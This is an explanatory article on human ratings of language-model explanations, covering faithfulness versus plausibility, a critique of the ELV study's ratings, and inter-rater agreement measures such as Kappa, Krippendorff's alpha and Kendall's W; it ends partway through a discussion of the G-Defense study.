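# Human ratings of natural-language explanations of model predictions

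## What raters are asked, and what an explanation is supposed to show

A natural-language explanation is one or more sentences that a language model generates to explain its prediction, such as the label it assigned to a text. People want such explanations so that they can find a model's errors and biases and decide when to rely on it. For those purposes, the explanation has to match the computation that caused the prediction. Nobody can check that match by reading the explanation alone, so researchers commonly take the easier step of asking people to score a sample of explanations. How much a good score reveals about the model is disputed.

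A model that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative might receive the review "The pasta was excellent, but we sat for an hour before the waiter brought it", predict negative, and add, "Negative, because the customer had to wait too long for the food." Explanations in research data can look stranger. *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what a person might write about a different review: "Positive, because the word 'wonderful' occurs within three words before the term food." This explanation is a rule about word positions that a classifier could also apply to other reviews.

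### Before, after or together with the prediction

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, formally describes three ways the explanation about the long wait could have come about. Here, x is the review, y is the prediction and z is the explanation.

In a predict-then-explain system, a model draws a prediction y from p(y | x), and then the same model or another one writes an explanation z from p(z | x, y). Because this explanation is post hoc, it cannot have caused the prediction, but it may still describe the cause correctly.

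An explain-then-predict system reverses the order. The model writes z from the review and then predicts y from z, with or without seeing x again. If the predicting step sees only the sentence about the long wait, the label does depend on that sentence. But Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a model can hardly write a reason for "negative" without having implicitly settled on "negative" first. The sentence need not include the grounds for that hidden choice. If the predicting step also sees the review, it can ignore the sentence. Reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model generates before its answer, also come in this order, and Sun warns that a coherent trace may still rationalise an answer after the fact.

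Joint systems produce the label and the explanation together, from p(y, z | x). Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a large network trained both to label texts and to imitate human explanations could learn the two skills without using the same information for both. They also found that explaining first, the order with the clearest causal link between explanation and label, produced the explanations that pointed least well to the right answer. They tested this by training a classifier to answer multiple-choice commonsense questions from explanations alone. It was right 84.84% of the time with human-written explanations, 62.00% with a joint model's, and 53.47% with those of a model that explained first and had never seen the answers in training.

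### What the words on the scales mean

Raters often score an explanation for informativeness, correctness and consistency, as they did for Zhou and colleagues. Informativeness is how much a rater thinks the explanation helps in understanding the prediction. "Because the customer had to wait" is more informative than "because the review is bad". Correctness is whether the explanation is true, which is separate from accuracy, whether the prediction is right. Consistency is whether the explanation fits the prediction or the input, and a study has to specify which. For a review that praises the pasta, the explanation in "Negative, because the pasta was excellent" is correct and fits the review but not the prediction.

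Other researchers use the same words differently. In *A Unified Encoder-Decoder Framework with Entity Memory* (2022), raters judged informativeness by ranking texts on how much information they contained, and correctness by how close an explanation's meaning was to that of a human-written reference. In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), raters scored informativeness from 1 to 7 based on how relevantly a text explained why readers should see a tweet as hateful. This score concerns the tweet, so a rater could give it without knowing that a model was involved.

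Such scores might be evidence of an explanation's plausibility or its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing and sensible an explanation seems to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's decision process. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is correct or true to the model's reasoning.

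Suppose that most reviews containing the word "waiter" in the training data were complaints, and that the model learned to label reviews by that word. The sentence about the long wait is then plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would be "Negative, because the review contains the word 'waiter'", which is implausible, and many raters would mark it down as silly. To see how the model behaves, researchers can give it a changed version of the input, called a counterfactual, such as "The waiter was charming and the pasta excellent." The model wrongly predicts negative for this review, and the explanation that cites the word "waiter" is still faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) also notes that an explanation can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind a wrong prediction.

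There is particular reason to expect explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, because many models that write explanations learn by imitating people. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations used for this and related purposes, and describes their contents as human justifications for the true label. A person who justifies labeling a review "negative" describes the review, because there is no model to describe. A model that imitates these justifications well will write plausible explanations based on the review, but they may not reflect how the prediction was made.

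Simulatability is how well an observer given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's prediction and the explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input. The usual measure is the observer's success with explanations minus success without them. An explanation that begins "Negative, because" reveals the prediction, so Hase and Bansal tested people on inputs other than the ones explained. In the restaurant example, someone who believes the sentence about the long wait will wrongly expect "positive" for the charming waiter. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related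 inputs.

### How a rating study works

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) is an early study in which people scored generated explanations. Its models read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The researchers themselves graded explanations for the first 100 test items from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (correct), with partial credit of k/n when an explanation contained k of the n arguments it needed. For a model that predicted the label before explaining it, they counted only the 80 items it labeled correctly, and 34.68% of the explanations were correct. Two models that explained first reached 49.8% and 64.27%.

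Camburu and colleagues concluded that the explain-first design gives more reason to trust that a right label was reached for the right reasons. The grades alone cannot support that conclusion, because they show only that the explanations were better arguments for the label. The design linked the explanations to the labels, because the labelling network saw only the explanation.

Later studies standardised the grading and gave it to outsiders. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), which worked with models that answer questions about images, illustrates most of the choices involved in a rating study. Crowdworkers saw the image, question, answer and explanation, and were asked, "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?" They chose yes, weak yes, weak no or no, which counted as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Three people rated each explanation, and its score was the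 average of their ratings. Having several raters also lets researchers calculate how much the raters agree.

Before rating, the crowdworkers had to answer the question themselves, and the researchers discarded ratings from anyone who got it wrong. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend teaching and testing the task in this way, since nobody can judge a justification for a label they do not understand. Answering first may also protect against persuasion, because raters who read the explanation before forming their own view may be scoring its effect on them. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which uses 3,000 human ratings of 200 question-and-answer pairs, people's plausibility ratings for an answer shifted when they read model-written arguments for or against it.

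Ratings also depend on who the raters are. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson even though a doctor may recognise it as flawed. Panels are often small, and Sun notes that cost tends to limit human evaluation to a small subset of the explanations. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three graduate students rated 80 explanations, each shown with the model's decision. Mean plausibility was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for models trained further to make their explanations more consistent with their decisions. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to show improvement. The researchers only wanted to check that the training had not made the explanations less readable, and they noted that faithfulness depends on internal signals "inaccessible to human annotators".

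Kayser and colleagues drew 300 random items for each model and dataset from those the model had answered correctly. In *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021), two annotators rated each of 250 random explanations per model and dataset, again only for correct predictions. Kayser and colleagues base this restriction on the assumption, which they call a simplification, that an explanation that justifies a wrong answer is always false.

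That is defensible if the aim is to find good justifications, but it removes some of the most useful cases for anyone who wants to know how the model decides. Raters would never see the review with the charming waiter. *e-SNLI* reports a real case in which a model wrongly labelled a pair of sentences as neutral, and its explanation left out the detail that the people in the first sentence were facing the camera. The researchers attributed the error to that omission.

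Hase and Bansal avoided the problem by balancing right and wrong predictions. They also asked about the model directly: "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Raters answered on a seven-point scale and were told to reward an explanation that showed the reasons for a prediction even when the prediction was wrong. (The explanations were of other kinds, such as lists of weighted words.) This question is much closer to faithfulness than asking whether an answer is justified, though it is less clear that raters can answer it.

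### Jacovi and Goldberg's objection

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they say, nobody can write an answer key of faithful explanations. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility, and that researchers should keep it out of any evaluation of faithfulness. For example, a rater who is asked whether the long wait is why the model predicted "negative" can only consider whether a long wait would be a good reason for that prediction.

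They apply the same reasoning to tests that rely on a dataset's correct labels. Faithful explanations should be as available for wrong predictions as for right ones, and using the correct labels brings in people's ideas of what the model should do.

They also do not accept better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. If a judge takes an explanation of a prediction about reoffending to be the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

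The objection is to people grading explanations, but people can still take part in tests. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the existing approaches to evaluating faithfulness, because the person's prediction is checked against the model's own output.

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) restates the argument as grounds for evaluating faithfulness without human judgement. It seems right that a rating does not measure faithfulness, but ratings may still carry information about it. Understanding a model is a matter of degree, and a rater who cannot see the computation can still be suspicious of an explanation about cold soup when the review mentions no soup. Ratings might also correlate with faithfulness across models or explanations. Such a correlation is worth looking for, since Jacovi and Goldberg themselves want researchers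 to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Testing whether ratings track faithfulness requires a measure of faithfulness that does not depend on ratings. Every such measure can be challenged because, as Sun observes, there is no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning. Many tests alter the input and check how the prediction changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model may change its answer because of a missing comma, give different answers to the same input, or keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed. When ratings and a test disagree, the test could therefore be wrong. Even so, if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, people's ratings should be an unreliable guide to how well an explanation predicts what the model does next, and experiments can check this.

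## A 2020 study that scored explanations for informativeness, correctness and consistency

Zhou and colleagues built ELV ("explanations as latent variables"), a text classifier that also wrote explanations of its labels, and then asked people to score the explanations. A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model assumes exists but that the data do not record. ELV treats the explanation connecting a sentence to its label as latent because people had written explanations for only a few of the training sentences.

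The researchers criticized earlier systems because nothing guaranteed that their explanations reflected how the prediction model made its decisions. They thought ELV did better on this and cited the human ratings as evidence.

ELV worked on two tasks. In sentiment classification, it labelled the opinion a restaurant or laptop review expresses about one term, such as "food". In relation extraction, it labelled the relation between two things in a sentence, such as a person and a job title. The explanation that "wonderful" occurs within three words before "food" is for the review "The only thing more wonderful than the food is the service."

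### Where the rule-like style came from

Wang, Qin and colleagues had collected the human explanations for *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (2019) through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They wanted to turn each explanation into a logical rule that a program could apply, so they gave the workers example explanations and a list of building blocks. One worker justified a negative label for the food in a review by noting that the word "overated" (the worker's spelling) "is within 2 words after term".

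The explanations therefore mention word positions because of the instructions given to the workers. A model that imitates these explanations will also mention word positions, whether or not those positions affect its labels.

Wang and colleagues also applied 75 restaurant explanations as literal rules. The rules' labels were right 85.4% of the time, but the rules found only 6.8% of the cases they should have found. ELV also started from 75 restaurant explanations, but it labels every review, so it must do much more than apply them as rules.

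### How ELV makes a prediction and explains it

ELV consists of a predictor and a generator. The predictor, a version of the language model BERT, takes a sentence x and some explanations z, computes p(y | x, z), and outputs a label y. The generator, a version of the text-generation model UniLM, takes a sentence and a label, computes q(z | x, y), and writes an explanation.

During training, y is the correct label, and the goal is to make it as probable as possible given x. An exact calculation would have to add up the contributions of every possible explanation, which is out of reach, so Zhou and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead:

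log p(y | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x, z) + log p(z | x) − log q(z | x, y)]

Here E is the average over explanations from the generator, and p(z | x) is the probability of an explanation given the sentence but not the label. The first term is high when the predictor reaches the correct label with the explanation's help. The other two terms together penalise explanations that are unlikely given the sentence.

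Training alternates between the generator and the predictor. The generator learns to imitate the human explanation if the sentence has one. Otherwise, it shifts towards explanations for which p(y | x, z) p(z | x) is high, meaning explanations that suit the sentence and lead the predictor to the correct label. The predictor then learns to output the correct label from the sentence, an explanation from the generator, and explanations of similar sentences.

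New sentences pose a problem, because the generator needs a label before it can write. Zhou and colleagues found that explanations written without one were often irrelevant or misleading. At test time ELV therefore works in this order:

1. It compares the new sentence with stored sentences that already have explanations, and retrieves the explanations of the ten most similar ones.
2. The predictor pairs each retrieved explanation with the new sentence, turns each pair into a list of 768 numbers, averages the ten lists and outputs a label.
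3. The generator takes the new sentence and this label, and writes a new explanation.

The raters scored only the new explanation from step 3. For the review about the hour's wait for pasta, the retrieved explanations might include "the word 'slow' occurs right before the term", which someone wrote about a different restaurant. That sentence could influence the label. The new explanation is post hoc, so the prediction would stay the same if someone deleted it or replaced it with its opposite.

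This order surprised a reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper by Zhou and colleagues. The reviewer had assumed from the introduction that the prediction would depend on the final explanation. After learning that it did not, the reviewer wrote that the method sounded "exactly like post-hoc explanation generation" and that the part that mattered was probably retrieving explanations from similar sentences.

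### The scores

Zhou and colleagues asked five graduate students to score explanations for 100 test items from the restaurant dataset, rating informativeness, correctness and consistency from 1 to 5. The students saw the review, the predicted label and the explanation. Their agreement was moderate, with a Kappa of 0.51.

They also scored explanations from three other generators. Two of these, a Seq2Seq network and a Transformer, were trained only on the human explanations. The third was UniLM, the pretrained model that ELV's generator started from, fine-tuned on the human explanations without feedback from a predictor.

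| Generator | Informativeness | Correctness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELV | 3.87 | 4.20 | 3.51 |
| UniLM | 3.48 | 3.94 | 3.14 |
| Transformer | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.62 |
| Seq2Seq | 2.43 | 3.27 | 2.68 |

ELV had the highest mean score on every scale. Zhou and colleagues concluded that its explanations are "relevant to the model's decision-making process" and credited the joint training of the generator and predictor.

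However, all four generators explained the same labels, which came from ELV's predictor. The Seq2Seq, Transformer and UniLM models played no part in those predictions and received no information about how the predictor worked. The students still gave UniLM's explanations 3.94 out of 5 for correctness.

The differences between the models' scores also fit poorly with the researchers' conclusion. UniLM beat Seq2Seq by 1.05 points on informativeness, 0.67 on correctness and 0.46 on consistency. ELV beat UniLM by only 0.39, 0.26 and 0.37. So the larger improvement came from using a generator pretrained on a great deal of other text, and that pretraining has nothing to do with ELV's predictor. If higher scores showed that explanations were more relevant to the decision process, most of the gain in relevance would have come simply from better writing.

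ELV's remaining lead could be due to joint training, as Zhou and colleagues believe. But joint training also let ELV's generator learn from 2,830 labelled restaurant reviews, while the UniLM baseline had only the 75 with human explanations. With more reviews and labels, a generator could learn which reasons usually go with "negative", and it would then write better explanations of negative labels, regardless of who or what assigned them.

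### Two meanings of consistency

The paper's main text describes consistency as being "with respect to the model prediction", but the appendix, which contains the rating protocol, defines it as whether the explanation is true of the input sentence. ELV's lowest score was 3.51, for consistency. This means that some explanations argued for a label other than the predicted one, if the students used the main text's definition, or that some misdescribed the review, if they used the appendix's. They probably followed the appendix, since it sets out the procedure.

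If consistency, as the appendix defines it, already covers whether an explanation is true of the sentence, then correctness presumably covers whether the stated reason would support the label. That is narrower than the usual meaning of "correct", which is "true".

An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how an explanation can score high for correctness but low for consistency. For a review that calls something "awful", ELV cited the word "unbearable". A rater could score this explanation high for correctness, because "unbearable" would be a good reason to label a review negative if the review contained it. But the word is not in the review, so the explanation should score low for consistency with the input. A rater who checked consistency with the prediction instead would score it high, because "unbearable" fits "negative".

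The other explanation comes from the relation task. The predicted relation was between a person and a job title, and ELV cited the word "family". That word does occur in the sentence, so the explanation is consistent with the input, but it is a poor reason to conclude that someone holds a job. A rater should score it low for correctness. It would probably do badly on informativeness too, because a reader who learns that "family" was the reason is likely to be more puzzled than before. (The five students scored only restaurant reviews, so this explanation was not among the ones they rated.)

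The two explanations have different implications for faithfulness. The one that cites "unbearable" is literally false for any model, because the word was not in the review the predictor received and so cannot have caused the label. A careful rater can catch this error. The explanation may still point to roughly the right part of the review, since a language model may represent "awful" and "unbearable" by similar numbers.

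A low rating is much less informative for the explanation that cites "family". Perhaps the training sentences about job titles often mentioned families, and the predictor learned to rely on the word. The explanation would then be faithful, like the one that cited "waiter". A researcher could test this by deleting "family" from the sentence and checking whether the predicted relation changes, which doesn't depend on whether the rater thinks the word is a bad reason.

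So ratings can help identify some false explanations, but raters may also give a true explanation a low score. When they give a false explanation a high score, the error is harder to fix because nothing they saw could show that the explanation was false.

### Why the same text must get the same score

A student in this study could base a score only on the review, the label and the explanation. Two classifiers might both label the pasta review negative, one because it contains the word "waiter" and the other because it mentions an hour's delay. If both came with the explanation "Negative, because the customer had to wait too long for the food," it would be true only of the second. A student would still have to give it the same score in both cases, because the review, label and explanation would be identical.

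More raters, expert raters or clearer definitions of the scales could make the score more precise but would not otherwise help, because the raters would still be scoring the same three pieces of text. Perfect agreement between raters would not help either, because they could all agree that a long wait is an excellent reason for a bad review.

When ELV's generator explains a prediction, it receives only the sentence and the label, and nothing from inside the predictor. It does not receive the ten retrieved explanations, which are the ones that could have influenced the label. If a completely different classifier, or a person guessing, replaced the predictor and the label was still "negative", the generator would write the same explanation and the students would have no reason to change their scores.

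The argument would fail if two models that make the same predictions always used the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind several existing tests of faithfulness and leave open whether it is valid. Even if it is, matching predictions on a sample of reviews would not be enough to show that two models reason the same way. The classifier that relies on "waiter" and the one that responds to delays make the same prediction for the pasta review, but they would make different predictions for the review with the charming waiter. A set of 100 restaurant reviews could easily contain none on which their predictions differ.

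Some of ELV's explanations may have described the predictor faithfully, but their scores would have been the same if they had not. Any evidence of faithfulness therefore has to come from something other than the ratings, such as the way the system learned.

### What joint training can add

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate generator that learns from human explanations and writes its own after the prediction is made. Its explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. ELV is similar, but its generator also gets feedback from the predictor during training. This feedback is the strongest argument Zhou and colleagues have that the explanations are linked to the decision process, and it does not depend on the ratings.

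The feedback improved the predicted labels somewhat. On the restaurant reviews, BERT without explanations had a macro-F1 of 75.4 (a score out of 100 for prediction quality that weights each label equally). A version of ELV in which only the predictor learned scored 76.2, and the full system scored 77.8. On the laptop reviews, the scores were 72.4, 74.1 and 75.2. The gains suggest that the generator's explanations helped train the predictor.

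But the feedback rewards the generator for explanations that would lead the predictor to the correct label if it received them, rather than for describing the predictor. A sentence about a long wait might earn a high reward even if the predictor normally relies on the word "waiter". The generator would then learn to write about long waits, and the training would not penalise it for not mentioning that word.

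The feedback may also be weak. When the review alone is enough for the predictor to be confident of the label, every reasonable explanation leads to about the same p(y | x, z), so the generator learns little about which one is better. Plain BERT's score of 75.4 suggests that the review alone was usually enough.

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, raise another difficulty. During ELV's training, the predictor may receive an explanation of the sentence it is labelling, which the generator wrote knowing the correct label. The explanation may therefore reveal the label, and the predictor can learn to rely on that clue, which it will not have at test time, when the explanations come from other sentences. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this difference between training and testing, and they included retrieved explanations in training to reduce it. To the extent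 that the difference remains, the way the predictor uses explanations in training is a poor guide to how it labels a new review.

### The test with corrupted explanations

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the quality of the retrieved explanations matters by replacing 80% of the words in them at random. Macro-F1 fell from 77.8 to 73.2 on the restaurant reviews and from 75.2 to 70.9 on the laptop reviews. Plain BERT scored higher on both, with 75.4 and 72.4. With an equal mix of intact and corrupted explanations, the scores were 76.9 on the restaurant reviews and 74.0 on the laptop reviews.

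This is good evidence that the predictor responds to the retrieved explanations, since random words would have done no harm if it had ignored them. It is weaker evidence that the predictor uses them as reasons, because an explanation that cites "overated" also reveals that a similar review was negative, and that alone could improve the label. Testing a version of ELV that received only the labels of the ten similar reviews would help distinguish these possibilities.

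Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as people would. In their experiments on number sequences, the label depended on which integer in a pair appeared more often. There were two possible pairs, and an extra digit indicated which one to use. When the explanation gave the two integers to compare, a person could have solved every item by counting. The model scored only about 75%, which a model can reach by looking at both pairs and ignoring which one applies. When the explanation listed all four integers, and the two pairs varied independently in the training data, the model scored above 99%.

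Hase and Bansal also tried ELV's retrieval method on the two relation datasets, with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, as the predictor. They trained only the predictor and did not let it use a sentence's own explanation. Its accuracy was 87.99% on TACRED and 76.46% on SemEval, slightly lower than the 88.29% and 76.94% RoBERTa achieved without explanations. Zhou and colleagues had reported small gains over BERT on both datasets for the equivalent version of ELV. Hase and Bansal did not test the full system or the restaurant reviews, so this is not a complete replication, but it makes the benefit of the retrieved explanations look fragile. A stronger language model may already have learned the information that the explanations provide.

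Corrupting 80% or even all of the words in a rated explanation could not have changed the label it explained. The corruption test therefore cannot support the claim that the rated explanations are relevant to the decision process, no matter how much macro-F1 dropped.

Such an explanation can affect predictions in one indirect way. In a second version of the system, for use when few labels are available, ELV labels new reviews, explains them and adds the confident cases to its store. A later review may then retrieve one of these explanations, which can influence that review's label but had no influence on the label it was written to explain. This version did much better than ordinary self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident labels. It scored 59.5 against 47.2 on the restaurant reviews and 63.6 against 42.3 on the laptop reviews.

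### The authors' own warning

The published paper includes a statement on the work's possible effects on society. In it, the researchers suggest uses in healthcare, criminal justice and finance, but warn that the generator's explanations are "not necessarily informative about how the model makes its predictions". They add that the generator can produce whatever seems to go with the predicted label, which they call a common drawback of explanation generators.

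Peer review strongly influenced the warning. The conference's program chairs had asked Zhou and colleagues to discuss the potential harms of their work at greater length, and a reviewer had noted the danger of very incorrect explanations in healthcare. The warning's wording closely follows that of the reviewer who objected to the post hoc design. The results section still claims that the explanations are relevant to the decision process, though the paper also gives a good reason to doubt this.

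Zhou and colleagues say that ELV partly mitigates the problem because the generated explanations feed back into the predictor's training through retrieval. They describe the training fairly, and this feedback gives some reason to expect the generator and the predictor to pick up related patterns. But the generator can still write a misleading explanation of a particular label.

The reviewer of Zhou and colleagues' paper gave an example of how this could happen. Someone who believes the explanation that "wonderful" occurs within three words before "food" will expect a positive label for "if anything here is wonderful, its food sure isn't", which a good classifier would label negative. The explanation would then have misled its reader about what the classifier does, even though it was true of the original review and gave a sensible reason for the label. Five students could still have given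 it top marks on all three scales. Zhou and colleagues replied that a generator could learn to write a more detailed explanation for the new review. The reviewer answered that this would not help a person who had relied on the first explanation.

Zhou and colleagues also defended writing the explanation after the label, arguing that this makes explanations more informative. The reviewer asked, "informative about what?" An explanation that the generator fits to the label can be more informative about why a review deserves that label, and the students' scores suggest that ELV's were. But the reviewer expected such explanations to be less informative about why the model had chosen the label.

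The reviewer suggested showing people the explanations that the predictor actually uses, preferably with a predictor that sees the explanation but not the review. For ELV as it stands, that would mean showing them ten explanations of other restaurant reviews. Those explanations are more likely to have influenced the label than the one the students scored, but most of them would probably score badly if rated on whether they are true of the review being classified.

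## Agreement between raters: Kappa and a 2026 study in which two measures conflict

Zhou and colleagues gave a single Kappa of 0.51 for their five students. Kappa is evidence that different raters give similar scores to the same items (reliability), but not that the scores measure what the researchers claim they measure (validity). The strength of that evidence depends on the formula, the scale and the items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, writes that measuring agreement has become more complex as researchers have moved from category labels to subjective judgements and continuous ratings.

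### Cohen's Kappa

Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 explanations justify their labels, answering yes or no. The obvious measure of agreement is the share of explanations on which their answers match. But two people who answered at random would also match some of the time, and they would match often if both usually answered yes. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction:

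κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here κ is Kappa, p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is how much the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have exceeded chance.

Cohen calculated p_e from how often each rater gives each answer. If rater A answers yes to a share a of the items and rater B to a share b, and their answers are unrelated, both answer yes with probability ab and both answer no with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). p_e is the sum of these two probabilities.

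Here are two invented samples, one in which most explanations are good and one that is more mixed:

| | Mostly good sample | Mixed sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters answer yes | 80 | 45 |
| Both raters answer no | 5 | 40 |
| Only rater A answers yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only rater B answers yes | 7 | 7 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In the mostly good sample, A answers yes 88 times and B 87 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.781, and Kappa is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. In the mixed sample, the raters answer yes 53 and 52 times. Chance agreement is 0.53 × 0.52 + 0.47 × 0.48 = 0.501, and Kappa is about 0.70.

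The raters disagree about 15 explanations in both samples, yet one Kappa is more than twice the other. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this prevalence problem in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). When one answer is much more common than the other, chance agreement is high. This leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, so a few disagreements lower Kappa sharply. Studies of explanations are prone to this problem because a good system gets mostly high ratings. Kappa can therefore fall as the explanations improve, even if the raters are just as careful.

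The 0.31 still reflects real disagreement about which explanations to reject. In the mostly good sample, A rejects 12 explanations and B rejects 13, but they have only five in common. Their agreement on rejections is 2 × 5 / (12 + 13), or 40%, compared with 91% on acceptances. In the mixed sample the two figures are 84% and 86%. Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting both figures alongside Kappa. Agreement on rejections matters most to someone who wants to find misleading explanations, and raw agreement of 85% can hide how low it is.

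### Ordered scales and larger panels

Cohen's original formula treats every mismatch alike, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. In 1968 he introduced weighted Kappa, which divides the weighted disagreement observed by the weighted disagreement expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. The researcher chooses how to weight each mismatch, usually by the distance between the two scores or by the square of that distance.

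Kappa can vary widely depending on how disagreements are weighted. Suppose two raters each score 100 explanations from 1 to 5, and each uses every score 20 times. They match on 60 explanations and differ by exactly one point on the other 40. Chance agreement is 20%, so unweighted Kappa is (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.50. If disagreements are weighted by distance, Kappa is 0.75, because the average distance between the scores is 0.40 and the average expected by chance is 1.6. If they are weighted by squared distance, the observed average is still 0.40 but the chance average is 4, so Kappa is 0.90.

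Fleiss' Kappa handles more than two raters. For each item, it computes the share of rating pairs that match. If three of five students give an explanation a 4 and two give it a 5, then 4 of the 10 pairs match. The average of this share over all items is p_o. The chance term p_e is how often two ratings drawn at random would match, calculated by squaring each score's share of all ratings and adding the squares. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's, and Fleiss' Kappa also ignores the order of the scores.

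Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can treat a scale as unordered, ordered or numerical. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole study, whichever items they belong to. If the researcher measures disagreement by squared differences and everyone rates everything, alpha is 1 minus the variance within items divided by the variance of all ratings. An alpha of 0.10 then means that 90% of the variance comes from people giving different scores to the same explanation. Alpha has its own version of the prevalence problem: when all the explanations are about equally good, D_e is small and alpha is low.

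Kendall's W compares rankings. Suppose that m raters each rank n items. For each item, add up its ranks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Unlike Kappa and alpha, it has no correction for chance. Random rankings by m raters give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.2 for five raters. Converting W to the average rank correlation between pairs of raters, (mW − 1) / (m − 1), makes it easier to compare with other measures. This correlation averages 0 for random rankings.

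### What "moderate" means for a Kappa of 0.51

The label "moderate" comes from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). They called a Kappa of up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They wanted benchmarks to discuss an example in which two neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". By these benchmarks, agreement is "fair" in the mostly good sample above and "substantial" in the mixed one.

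The label is even less helpful for the 0.51 that Zhou and colleagues reported, because they do not say which Kappa they used. Cohen's Kappa takes only two raters, so with five students they must have averaged it over pairs or used something like Fleiss' Kappa. If the figure is unweighted, the students may rarely have been more than one point apart, as in the example with a Kappa of 0.50. If it uses squared distances and the scores were spread evenly, the typical gap between two students was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale.

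They also give one figure for informativeness, correctness and consistency together. A separate figure for consistency would be especially useful because the paper defines that scale in two ways. If some students checked explanations against the prediction and others against the review, their consistency scores should have differed, but high agreement on the other two scales could hide this.

Comparing several generators may also have raised the agreement figure of 0.51. The students scored some generators' explanations far lower than ELV's, and raters can more easily agree beyond chance when they judge a mix of good and bad explanations. If the 0.51 covers all four generators, agreement on ELV's explanations alone could have been lower.

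### G-Defense: low alpha, high W

A more recent study reports rater agreement in much more detail, but its figures seem to contradict each other. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents G-Defense, a system that classifies news claims as true, half-true or false and explains its verdicts.

G-Defense first has a language model, GPT-3.5, split a claim into smaller claims and link them in a graph. One example claim is that the US Congress passed the 22nd Amendment to prevent Franklin D. Roosevelt's re-election. Its parts are that Congress passed the amendment and that the purpose was to stop Roosevelt. For each part, the system retrieves unverified reports and writes two competing explanations, one for the part being true and one for it being false. A separate model, Flan-T5-large, then predicts the verdict from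 the graph and these explanations. Finally, GPT-3.5 uses the graph and the predicted verdict to judge each part and write a summary. The verdict in the example was "half". According to the summary, Congress did pass the amendment, but to limit the terms of all future presidents.

Five English-speaking adults rated G-Defense's explanations for 30 claims from 1 to 5 on four scales. Misleadingness, where lower is better, is whether the explanation fits the claim's true verdict. Informativeness is how much new background and context it provides. Soundness is whether it seems valid and logical, and readability covers grammar and flow. The raters also scored explanations from other systems, including L-Defense (the same group's earlier system) and an "Oracle" (GPT-3.5 given the true verdict). G-Defense did better than every system except the Oracle on all four scales.

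The agreement figures are in the table below, with the rank correlations that follow from W:

| Scale | Alpha | Normalised alpha | Kendall's W | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Soundness | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Readability | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

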